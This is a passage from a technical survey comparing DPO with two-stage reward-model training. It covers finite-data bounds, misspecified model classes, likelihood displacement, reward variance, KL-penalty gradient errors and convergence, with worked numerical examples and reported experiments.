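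One set of datasets would cover the target policy progressively less well, with coverage coefficients C of 2, 20 and 200 and the same number of labels. If the bound for χPO describes its typical behaviour, its shortfall in reward should grow roughly in proportion to √C. Another set would keep the target's coverage fixed but include fewer examples of other responses that the trained policy might wrongly favour. This should make DPO worse without affecting χPO. Both methods would need equally careful tuning of β and the stopping time, because one well-chosen pass of DPO did about as well as χPO on summaries.

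If carefully tuned DPO matched χPO even as the other responses became rare, the four-response example would be a correct but unusual worst case. If DPO did worse, as predicted, the next step would be to repeat the second test with a large language model. This would mean removing certain kinds of response from the comparison data and checking whether the trained model starts to produce them.

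## Whether the two-stage and direct routes agree when assumptions fail

DPO and two-stage training have the same optimum only under conditions that real training rarely meets, such as unlimited data and a policy class that contains the optimum. When these conditions fail, one can still compare the two routes by comparing rewards. The goal of two-stage training is the best available policy for its fitted reward, while DPO's policy is already the best one for its own implicit reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the difference between the routes depends on which of the two rewards is more accurate.

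### Finite data and correct models

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study the case where both model classes contain the right answer. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of d_P features, up to normalisation. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training finds exact optima. Leaving out logarithms and coverage factors, the suboptimality gaps on reward alone are

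- two-stage: √(d_R / n) + β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref);
- DPO: d_P / (βn) + β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref).

Here π_best maximises reward without a penalty. The KL term appears because both routes optimise the regularised objective but the gap ignores the penalty.

Two-stage training can remove the KL term by lowering β towards zero, but DPO cannot because its other term grows as β falls. The best β for DPO and the resulting total are both of order √(d_P/n). With 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, DPO would need about 100 times as many comparisons as two-stage training. Lowering β is harmless for two-stage training here only because of an assumption in the omitted factors that the comparisons cover every feature direction.

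If β is fixed and the dimensions are equal, DPO's statistical term is smaller than the two-stage term once n exceeds d/β², or 10,000 comparisons for d = 100 and β = 0.1. This advantage probably comes more from the proof than from the method, because the inequality Zhao and colleagues use for their fast rates also gives two-stage training a 1/n rate. It bounds the regularised gap by the squared reward error divided by β. The numbers of features are the more informative part of the comparison.

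### When a reward is simpler than a policy

The optimal policy's log-probabilities combine the base model's log-probabilities with the reward divided by β, so in Nika and colleagues' setting the policy features must represent both. This is even harder when the policy generates text token by token.

Suppose a response has two tokens and β = 1. If the first token is B, the reward is always 1. If it is A, the reward is 2 when the second token is correct and 0 otherwise, and the base model chooses the correct one 10% of the time. Under the closed-form solution, starting with A is worth log(0.9 + 0.1·e²) = 0.49, less than the 1 for starting with B. If the base model chose the correct second token 90% of the time, starting with A would be worth 1.91. The policy's first-token probabilities therefore have to reflect the base model's second-token probabilities as well as the reward function, which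 is the same in both cases.

Shi and colleagues build a similar two-token problem in which only k of the d first-token features affect the reward. The value of starting with a given token can still depend on all d features, because that value is an average over the base model's continuations. When the second token's parameters are known, a reward estimator that searches for the best sparse weights has error of order k·log d / n on the compared pairs. DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For d = 4,096 and k = 10, the second rate is about 49 times the first, ignoring constants.

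Searching for the best sparse weights is rarely feasible when d is large. A practical alternative is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which gives an error bound of √(k·log d / n). Ignoring constants, this is below d/n only for n up to about 200,000. Developers could exploit the advantage the theorem describes, but ordinary reward models have no sparsity penalty, so they don't get it automatically. There is some evidence that they benefit anyway. When Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on between 1,000 and 9,000 safety comparisons, a reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

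### Model classes that are too small

Unlimited data removes these sampling errors but does not help if a model class lacks the right answer. Shi and colleagues compare exact solutions on the regularised objective:

| Reward class | Policy class | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains the optimum | Tie |
| Contains the true reward | Too small | Two-stage is at least as good, and sometimes better |
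| Too small | Contains the optimum | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Too small | Too small | Tie if the reward class matches the policies' implicit rewards; otherwise either can win |

In the running example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, suppose again that the model must give the second and third responses equal probability. With the correct rewards, two-stage training finds the best such policy, 0.185, 0.407 and 0.407. DPO trained on pairs from the base model gives 0.204, 0.398 and 0.398, which is only 0.001 worse. If judges compare only the first and second responses, DPO ends up 0.0075 worse than the best policy, so its result depends on which pairs they compare.

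Now suppose the policy is unrestricted but the reward model must give the second and third responses the same score. The fitted reward model scores both 1.33 higher than the first. Two-stage training returns a policy with probabilities of 0.209, 0.475 and 0.316. This policy falls 0.100 short of the optimum, while DPO reaches the optimum.

Collecting new comparisons during training helps in only some of these cases. If only the policy class is too small, online DPO can remain worse than two-stage training, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the regularised objective. If both classes are too small in the same way, online DPO can beat both offline methods, because the new labels improve the implicit reward on the responses the policy generates.

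Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rewards that are not quite linear. If the best linear approximation to the reward is off by at most ε, two-stage training can lose an extra 2ε however much data it has. For DPO, they bound the extra loss by the smaller of 2ε and a term proportional to β times a KL divergence between two policies, and suggest lowering β to shrink that term. This works only if the KL divergence stays bounded as β falls. When the second and third responses must have equal probability, no policy has an average reward above 1.5, so a gap of 0.5 from the best possible policy remains at every β.

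Shi and colleagues think a weak policy class is the more common problem, because the optimal policy is usually more complicated than the reward. But developers sometimes make the reward model much smaller than the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. In experiments with GPT-2, Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The results agreed with the theory when one of the two was weak. However, the strong-reward runs used the true reward, so they do not show how often a fitted reward model would be good enough.

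### DPO as a misspecified estimator

The losses in the running example were small, but a restricted policy can also make DPO worse than no training. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, start from a geometric picture. The implicit rewards of all available policies form a surface in the space of possible rewards. With unlimited labels, DPO picks the point on this surface that minimises

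sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) × KL(true preference probability ‖ predicted probability).

If the policy class can represent the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO recovers it regardless of how often each pair of responses is compared. Otherwise, the number of comparisons for each pair determines which errors remain in the reward DPO learns.

Their example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The base model returns each a third of the time. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities for the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best response less likely.

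Suppose 90% of comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. Judges usually prefer the middle one, so DPO raises θ to fit these labels, and the best response becomes less likely. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large β, but the same reversal occurs at β = 1:

| Method | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between middle and worst | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
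| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Two-stage with the correct rewards | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

The base model produces each response a third of the time, so poor coverage cannot explain DPO's failure. The failure does not contradict Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO under all-policy coverage, because that guarantee assumes accurate implicit rewards and no policy in this class has them. However, the failure requires one pair to be compared much more often than the others. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO goes the wrong way only when middle–worst comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data. Independent draws from this base model would make all three pairs equally common.

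The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward. It allows only adjustments that leave the two-stage optimum unchanged, to a first approximation around the base model. In the example, θ only moves probability between the best and middle responses near the base model, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the optimum there. Adding 1.5 to each lets DPO fit all three preference probabilities exactly with θ = −0.5/β, regardless of how often each pair is compared. At β = 1 the resulting policy has an average reward of 1.20. The policy matches the two-stage result only when β is large, because only then does it stay close enough to the base model for the approximation to hold.

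With n comparisons, AuxDPO has 2n adjustments and a penalty that discourages forbidden ones. A large network usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. Ruling out forbidden adjustments completely would then typically force every adjustment to zero and turn the method back into DPO, so AuxDPO's behavior depends heavily on the penalty's weight. When Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on general chat comparisons, AuxDPO raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, from 25.4% to 39.3%, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 31.7% for IPO. These differences are large, but the experiments included no two-stage model, so they don't show whether AuxDPO moved closer to the two-stage solution.

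### Is the equivalence conditional on the base model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a stronger claim, which does not depend on small model classes. They argue that DPO and two-stage training optimise the same objective only if every compared pair satisfies

log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β.

When the inequality fails, the base model gives the worse response so much more probability than the better one that the regularised optimum does not reverse their order. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO then optimises only for an improvement over the base model and can produce a policy that still gives the worse response the higher probability.

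The running example violates the condition at β = 2. For the first two responses, the left side is log(0.3/0.5) = −0.511 and the right side is −0.5. As noted earlier, the regularised optimum in this case makes the first response slightly more likely than the second despite its lower reward. With unlimited comparisons, DPO still finds exactly this optimum, because its derivation needs only that β times the difference in log-ratios equals the difference in rewards, and this holds whichever response is more likely.

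So the routes still agree, and any problem lies in the objective they share. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that two-stage training also gives the worse response a higher probability in such cases, but they regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and KL. In the example, lowering β below 1.96 makes the second response more likely than the first under either route.

They also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to correct the order. However, these comparisons start with a weight of one half, like all others, and when labels are noisy, the gradients cancel out at the regularised optimum, where training should stop.

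Their remedy changes the objective. It adds γ times the average of log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) over the dataset, which leads approximately to a DPO loss with a margin:

−log σ( r_π(x, y_w) − r_π(x, y_l) − γ · (1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

In the example, γ = 0.0041 is enough to restore the order of the first two responses at β = 2. For long texts the reciprocals are extremely large, so a practical implementation must rescale them. A second version avoids the reciprocals by requiring each preferred response to have a minimum log-probability advantage.

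Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard after training with the margin loss and 28.9% after training with DPO. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 26.6% and 25.1%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between random seeds. The experiments support adding a margin, but they don't test the equivalence claim because they include no two-stage model.

### When the preference model is wrong

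Both routes do worse when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues' result implies that the two routes reach the same wrong answer if policies are unrestricted and a best-fitting reward exists. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives this answer.

For each pair of responses, the comparison data determine the probability that one wins when the two are compared. A Bradley–Terry model can represent these probabilities exactly if and only if each response can be assigned a positive strength h such that, in every compared pair, the odds that y beats y′ are h(y)/h(y′). Otherwise, fitting the model minimises the same weighted sum of KL divergences as in the geometric account of DPO, so the result again depends on how often each pair appears.

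How often each pair is compared can greatly affect the result. In the earlier cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, the fitted rewards are equal only when all three pairs are compared equally often. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, A's fitted reward is 0.56 above B's and 0.28 above C's. At β = 0.1, starting from equal base probabilities, both routes return A about 94% of the time, although two thirds of judges prefer C to A.

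Pukdee and colleagues also show that a perfect Bradley–Terry fit need not mean that anyone's preferences have this form. If the winners and losers for a prompt are independent draws from two distributions p⁺ and p⁻, the model holds exactly, with reward

r(x, y) = log(p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x)).

When developers label every response from a strong model as the winner and every response from a weak model as the loser, the reward measures how much more likely the strong model was to write a text. If the strong model uses bullet points in 60% of answers and the weak one in 20%, bullet points alone give a response a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, whether or not readers like them.

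### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) drops the hidden reward and maximises an estimate of the policy's win rate over the base model. The estimate uses a fitted preference model ĝ(y, y′), which predicts the probability that y beats y′, and a fitted model of the distribution that generated the compared responses. Developers may not know this distribution if the responses came from elsewhere.

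For a comparison of y₁ and y₂, let Z be 1 if judges preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let w(y) be the policy's probability of y divided by the estimated source probability. The comparison contributes

½ · (average of ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂) over the policy's responses y) + ½ · (w(y₁) − w(y₂)) · (Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)).

The first part is the preference model's prediction. The second uses the actual labels to correct it.

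In the running example, the policy that always returns the third response has a true win rate of 76%. Suppose the preference model predicts 50% for every pair, but the source probabilities are right. The first part gives 50% and the correction averages 26 points, so the estimate is right. If the preference model is correct instead, Z − ĝ averages zero, so wrong source probabilities do not bias the estimate. If the preference model always predicts 50% and the third response's source probability is also wrong, at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the estimate is 63%.

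The method therefore protects against one wrong component but not two. If both are only slightly wrong, their errors partly cancel, because the remaining error behaves like the product of the two. The method also relies on the probability ratios that make coverage difficult. With long responses, a few very large values of w can dominate the estimate unless the policy stays close to the source of the data.

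### Head-to-head experiments

In 2024, two studies shifted opinion towards PPO after DPO's early success. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that DPO can exploit responses outside the data. PPO consistently did better in their benchmarks when they normalised the advantages, used large batches and slowly updated the base model in the penalty. Hamish Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led DPO by at most 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that carefully tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

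More recent results depend heavily on the starting model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with direct optimisation of a reward on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each run started from either a published instruction-tuned model or a version with further supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table gives win rates against the published model over 800 prompts, excluding ties, with 95% intervals in brackets.

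| Starting model | DPO | Direct reward optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, published | 46.9% (42.4–51.5) | 72.4% (68.5–75.9) |
| Qwen, after SFT | 82.0% (78.9–84.7) | 73.8% (70.4–77.0) |
| Gemma, published | 47.1% (41.5–52.8) | 68.4% (63.3–73.1) |
| Gemma, after SFT | 54.2% (49.9–58.5) | 75.9% (72.0–79.3) |

Optimising the reward did better in three of the four cases. But for Qwen, the extra fine-tuning raised DPO's win rate by 35 points and reversed the ranking of the two methods. The win rates also don't compare the methods directly, and ties were common, making up 507 of 800 results for DPO on the published Gemma model.

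Differences in experimental design can also favour one route. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data, trains reward models on half of each dataset and uses the other half for PPO and DPO. Both routes learn from the same number of labels, but the PPO route uses twice as many prompts. For one 3-billion-parameter policy, the reward model started from a 14-billion-parameter model, so any advantage for PPO in that case could come from the reward model's size.

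### What published recipes use

Several published recipes from 2025 combine the routes. Meta said it trained Llama 4 with light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO. The Allen Institute for AI put DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for OLMo 3. Its preference data included pairs in which a strong model wrote the winning response and a much weaker one wrote the losing response, a construction that satisfies the Bradley–Terry model automatically. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, using rules to check answers in mathematics and code and reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

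*Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats explicit reward models, direct losses and group-based methods as options in one design space. Developers' training recipes are weak evidence about which route learns more from a given set of comparisons, because developers also choose methods for cost, stability and the kind of reward available.

### Separating statistical from tuning differences

A controlled experiment would use a known reward to generate Bradley–Terry labels and score the trained policies on the regularised objective. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another reward-based method, argues that a fair comparison of such methods needs the same reward model, the same prompts and an equal budget of generated responses. A comparison with DPO also needs the same labels and a reward model no larger than the policy. Five kinds of run would then separate the main explanations:

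1. DPO on n labels.
2. A reward model fitted to the same n labels, followed by policy optimisation.
3. DPO on the same pairs, with exact preference probabilities in place of labels.
4. Policy optimisation with the true reward.
5. A regression that fits the policy's implicit rewards to the scores from the second run's reward model, using only the original pairs.

Each method would get the same number of trial settings and the same held-out comparisons for choosing among them. If two-stage training leads because rewards are easier to learn, its lead over DPO should shrink as n rises from 1,000 to 100,000. If the lead comes from tuning, it should shrink when each method gets 50 trial settings instead of 5, with n fixed. A gap between the third and fourth runs that remains after both changes would suggest that the cause is the policy class, the choice of pairs or the optimiser. Repeating those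 runs with a larger policy would test whether the policy class is responsible.

The fifth run uses the reward model's information but generates no new responses. If it matches the second run, the benefit comes from the reward model. If it does no better than DPO, the benefit comes from generating responses during training. The starting model changed DPO's results with Qwen by 35 points, so the whole experiment would need at least two starting models for its ranking to be informative.

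## Whether training reaches the solution the theorems assume

Most of the guarantees apply to exact optima, which training only approximates with a limited number of noisy gradient steps. Each step changes parameters that all responses share, so it also changes the probabilities of responses that don't appear in any comparison.

### How both responses can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 1 and the rejected response's by 3. The difference grows by 2 and the loss falls, although both responses are now less likely. Their probability moves to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not control which ones.

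If each response had its own adjustable number, a gradient step on a single comparison would always make the preferred response more likely. Shared parameters remove that assurance, and sometimes this helps. Song and colleagues show this with their three responses that share two features. The feature weights are now 1 and 10, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The base model returns each response a third of the time, and judges again compare only the first two. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the first response the best and contradict its conclusion.)

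The policy's log-probabilities are linear in the same features, so DPO extrapolates to the third response as a linear reward model would. With unlimited labels and β = 1, the trained policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. The two compared responses lose nearly all their probability to the third, which is better but which no judge has seen. The preferred responses in the data also became less likely in the earlier simulation with 100 responses, under both DPO and two-stage training.

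This works only because the reward is linear in the features. If the third response were the worst, the labels and the trained policy would not change, and the policy would still return that response 99% of the time.

### Probability that moves to the opposite meaning

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred responses. In each run, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each response was one token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

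| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of preferred token | Opposing or weaker answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None; other spellings of Yes gained |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability went to the same answer with different capitalization or spacing. The harm came when the two responses had similar meanings.

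A simplified model shows why. The network turns the prompt into a hidden vector, and a token's score is the product of this vector and the token's own vector. Suppose each vector is a single number, and the tokens' numbers lie on a scale from no to yes, with −2 for Never, −1 for No and 1 for Yes. To favour No over Never, training must raise the hidden number. Raising it by 1 changes the three scores by −2, −1 and +1. Probabilities of 5% for Never, 85% for No and 10% for Yes then become 1%, 53% and 46%. The odds of No against Never rise from 17 to 46, as the loss requires, but Yes gains most. Real vectors have thousands of entries, and Razin and colleagues prove that the same products between vectors determine which tokens gain.

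The effect can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models generate pairs of responses to unsafe prompts. They used a judge model to identify refusals, always ranked a refusal above compliance, and used a reward model to rank pairs in which both responses were of the same kind. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on these comparisons with DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models had generated these pairs themselves, so sampling from the starting policy does not prevent the problem.

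The proposed remedy is to remove comparisons whose responses look too similar to the model. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖².

A high score predicts displacement. When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 comparisons from a general chat dataset, the preferred responses' log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the size of the fall.

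For the safety data, they normalized the scores for length and kept only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding a fine-tuning term for the preferred responses did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The filter therefore discards at least 85% of the labels, which is expensive if people supplied them. It may also be unnecessary for general chat, where DPO often improves models despite displacement.

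Filtering need not conflict with the earlier advice to compare responses of similar quality, because two equally good answers can have very different hidden vectors.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Policy gradients depend on differences between the scores of the policy's own responses. If a reward model gives these responses nearly equal scores, training is slow even if it ranks every pair correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the variance of these scores the reward variance.

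For a policy with one adjustable number per response, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the number for y is

π(y) · (r̂(y) − average r̂).

The length of the whole gradient is at most the standard deviation of the scores. In the running example, the base model's reward variance is 0.61. Suppose instead that a reward model gives the three responses scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and gives a score of 2 to an even better response that the base model almost never produces. The ranking is perfect, but the gradient is about 100 times smaller than in the running example.

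Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3),

where the variance is an average over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 10,000 raises this lower bound about 22-fold. A small gradient could in principle grow quickly once training begins, but the proof shows that higher derivatives of the objective are small too, which rules this out. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and its hidden factors depend on the response length, the network and β. It applies to the true reward as well as the fitted one.

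They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response much higher than everything else. Training with it then takes time at most of order 1/p, where p is the starting policy's probability of that response.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE. They used a strong published reward model as the true reward. They fitted other reward models to different mixtures of existing comparisons and comparisons of the starting policy's own responses, then put all the scores on the same scale. The table shows some of the rewards they used.

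| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on existing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted only to existing responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

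The compressed reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a fitted reward model raised true quality more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where an inaccurate reward model's gains level off sooner and can reverse.

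Multiplying every score by 10 would increase the reward variance a hundredfold, but it would move the optimum exactly as dividing β by 10 would. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one language model quickly may train another slowly.

### Explicit and implicit rewards on new responses

The reward model in two-stage training and DPO's implicit reward behave differently on new responses, even when they start from the same network and use the same comparisons and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace this difference to how training on one comparison changes the rewards of other responses.

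Suppose the hidden vectors stay fixed. A step on a comparison then changes an explicit model's score for a new response in proportion to

h_new · (h_w − h_l),

where h is the hidden vector for a whole response. The new response gains if it resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one, whatever words it uses. For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, and each pair has its own coefficient. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, especially if either token would have fitted in the other's place. Raising the reward of "Yes" can therefore lower that of "Sure".

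In the extreme case, every training response is a single token. If the hidden vectors are fixed, the DPO loss changes only the output weights of tokens that appear in the comparisons. The relative probability of two tokens outside the data therefore never changes, so their implicit rewards stay equal and accuracy on such pairs remains 50%. An explicit reward model can rank these tokens correctly if its hidden vectors separate good responses from bad ones.

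Razin and colleagues tested this with responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the responses perfectly in their original wording. When the responses were paraphrased, explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. In more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit rewards also did better on paraphrased and translated chat responses. But when the tests moved from chat to mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better. The advantage of explicit rewards is therefore mainly that they handle changes in wording better.

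Razin and colleagues showed that an implicit reward model can recognise good answers without being able to write them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a graph once. The implicit model identified valid cycles with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, but could not generate any. This is a counterexample to some researchers' suggestion that implicit rewards are worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

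Two-stage training has a further safeguard against the paraphrase problem, because the reward model directly scores any paraphrase the policy generates during training. DPO on a fixed dataset does not evaluate paraphrases that are absent from the dataset.

### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

Even with a good reward model, the KL penalty may not work as the theorems assume. Programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. Let t = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) for a response y sampled from the policy π. Both t and t + e^(−t) − 1 equal the KL divergence on average, and the second is usually less noisy. A third estimate, t²/2, is slightly biased but accurate when π is close to π_ref.

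Putting one of these estimates into the training loss and differentiating it automatically usually gives the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Changing the policy changes both the value of t and how often each response appears, but automatic differentiation of the estimate accounts only for the change in value.

| Estimate | Correct on average? | What its derivative gives on average |
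|---|---|---|
| t | Yes | Zero, so no penalty |
| t + e^(−t) − 1 | Yes | The gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reversed divergence |
| t²/2 | No | The correct gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) |

The derivative of t is ∇log π(y | x), which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged. The derivative of t²/2 is t · ∇log π(y | x), which is the correct formula. PPO as described earlier avoids the problem because it subtracts t from the reward and multiplies the result by ∇log π.

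Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training libraries, among the projects that these errors may affect. The published pseudocode for GRPO puts the low-noise estimate in the loss and so penalises the reversed divergence. That penalty leads to a different optimum:

π(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / (λ − r(x, y)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the running example at β = 1, this gives 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566 instead of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, a loss of only 0.013 on the intended objective. At β = 0.1 the difference is much larger. The intended optimum returns the worst response about once in 200 million attempts, while the optimum for the reversed penalty returns it 2.5% of the time.

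Tang and Munos found the same dependence on distance in experiments. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, and the policy stayed close to the base model. The correct penalty and the reversed one gave similar rewards at each KL level, while differentiating t gave the least reward for a given KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising KL alone. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, but the reversed one made little progress.

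A second error affects penalties computed token by token. An early token influences which tokens follow, and therefore how far the later predictions diverge, but differentiating each token's penalty separately ignores this influence. The correct gradient multiplies ∇log π for each token by the sum of t from that token to the end of the response. In the imitation experiment, gradients for the whole response reduced KL faster than the best token-level version.

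*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) later found the same practical ranking when it compared the three estimates on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps. With t in the loss, the policy drifted without restraint. The low-noise estimate produced sudden spikes in the gradient, while t²/2 stayed stable. The spikes probably come from e^(−t), which becomes very large when the policy gives a response a much lower probability than the base model does.

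But t²/2 gives the correct gradient only for responses from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that all three gradients are biased when an older policy generated the responses, though the bias of t²/2 is generally smaller. PPO and GRPO have this bias whenever they take several steps on one batch.

### What is known about convergence

Given a correct gradient, convergence is easier to guarantee for DPO in the simplest setting, where the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to normalisation. DPO is then a logistic regression, like fitting a linear reward model. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is global, and gradient descent with small enough steps brings the loss arbitrarily close to its infimum, even if no exact minimiser exists.

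The regularised objective in two-stage training is concave in the probabilities, but not in the parameters that a softmax converts into probabilities, even when each response has its own parameter. Guarantees of fast convergence are therefore scarce, and the 1/p bound for reward training covers only the simplest policies, those with a separate parameter for each response. The gradient also nearly vanishes when a policy is almost deterministic. Natural policy gradient fixes this in theory, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and column for every parameter, which is impossible for a large model.

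The choice of pairs affects how quickly DPO converges as well as its statistical accuracy, because it determines how much each error contributes to the gradient. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) prove that with exact gradients, DPO converges linearly when pairs are chosen uniformly and quadratically when they are chosen by the researchers' own online sampler. Linear convergence multiplies the error by a constant factor at each step, as in 0.1, 0.05, 0.025. Quadratic convergence roughly squares it, as in 0.1, 0.01, 0.0001. A practical version of the sampler outperformed ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on a safety dataset. Because gradients from finite batches are noisy, this result supports using the sampler but does not confirm the quadratic rate.

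### Early stopping, learning rate and repeated passes

When a loss has no finite minimiser, the length of training determines how far the policy moves. Take a pair with a single label, and let z be the preferred response's log-ratio minus the other's. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, z follows

βz + e^(βz) − 1 = β²τ,

where τ is the learning rate times the number of steps, in suitable units. Doubling the learning rate therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of passes over the data.

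| β | z at τ = 100 | z at τ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 44 |

In the short run, the smallest β leaves the policy closest to the base model because β also multiplies the gradient. A penalty weight should do the opposite. Widely used optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, which removes much of this effect, but z still depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Two DPO runs with the same β can therefore have very different effective regularisation.

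Repeated passes over the data make β even less effective at keeping the policy close to the base model. When Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model for five passes over the summarisation data, DPO drifted further from the base model on validation prompts than HyPO, which penalises KL divergence on the policy's own responses. In the earlier summarisation experiments, extra passes also lowered DPO's win rate. Stopping early acts as a penalty that the theorems leave out, and it is often more effective than β.

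Two-stage training with a correct KL gradient has a finite optimum, so a run that stops early usually ends somewhere between the base model and that optimum. Developers often stop after a few passes to keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Longer runs may also miss the optimum. In small simulations by Tang and Munos, training with the correct gradient still levelled off at some distance from it, and this distance shrank only when they used more samples per step. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also reduces the effect of this sampling noise.

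### What to log during training

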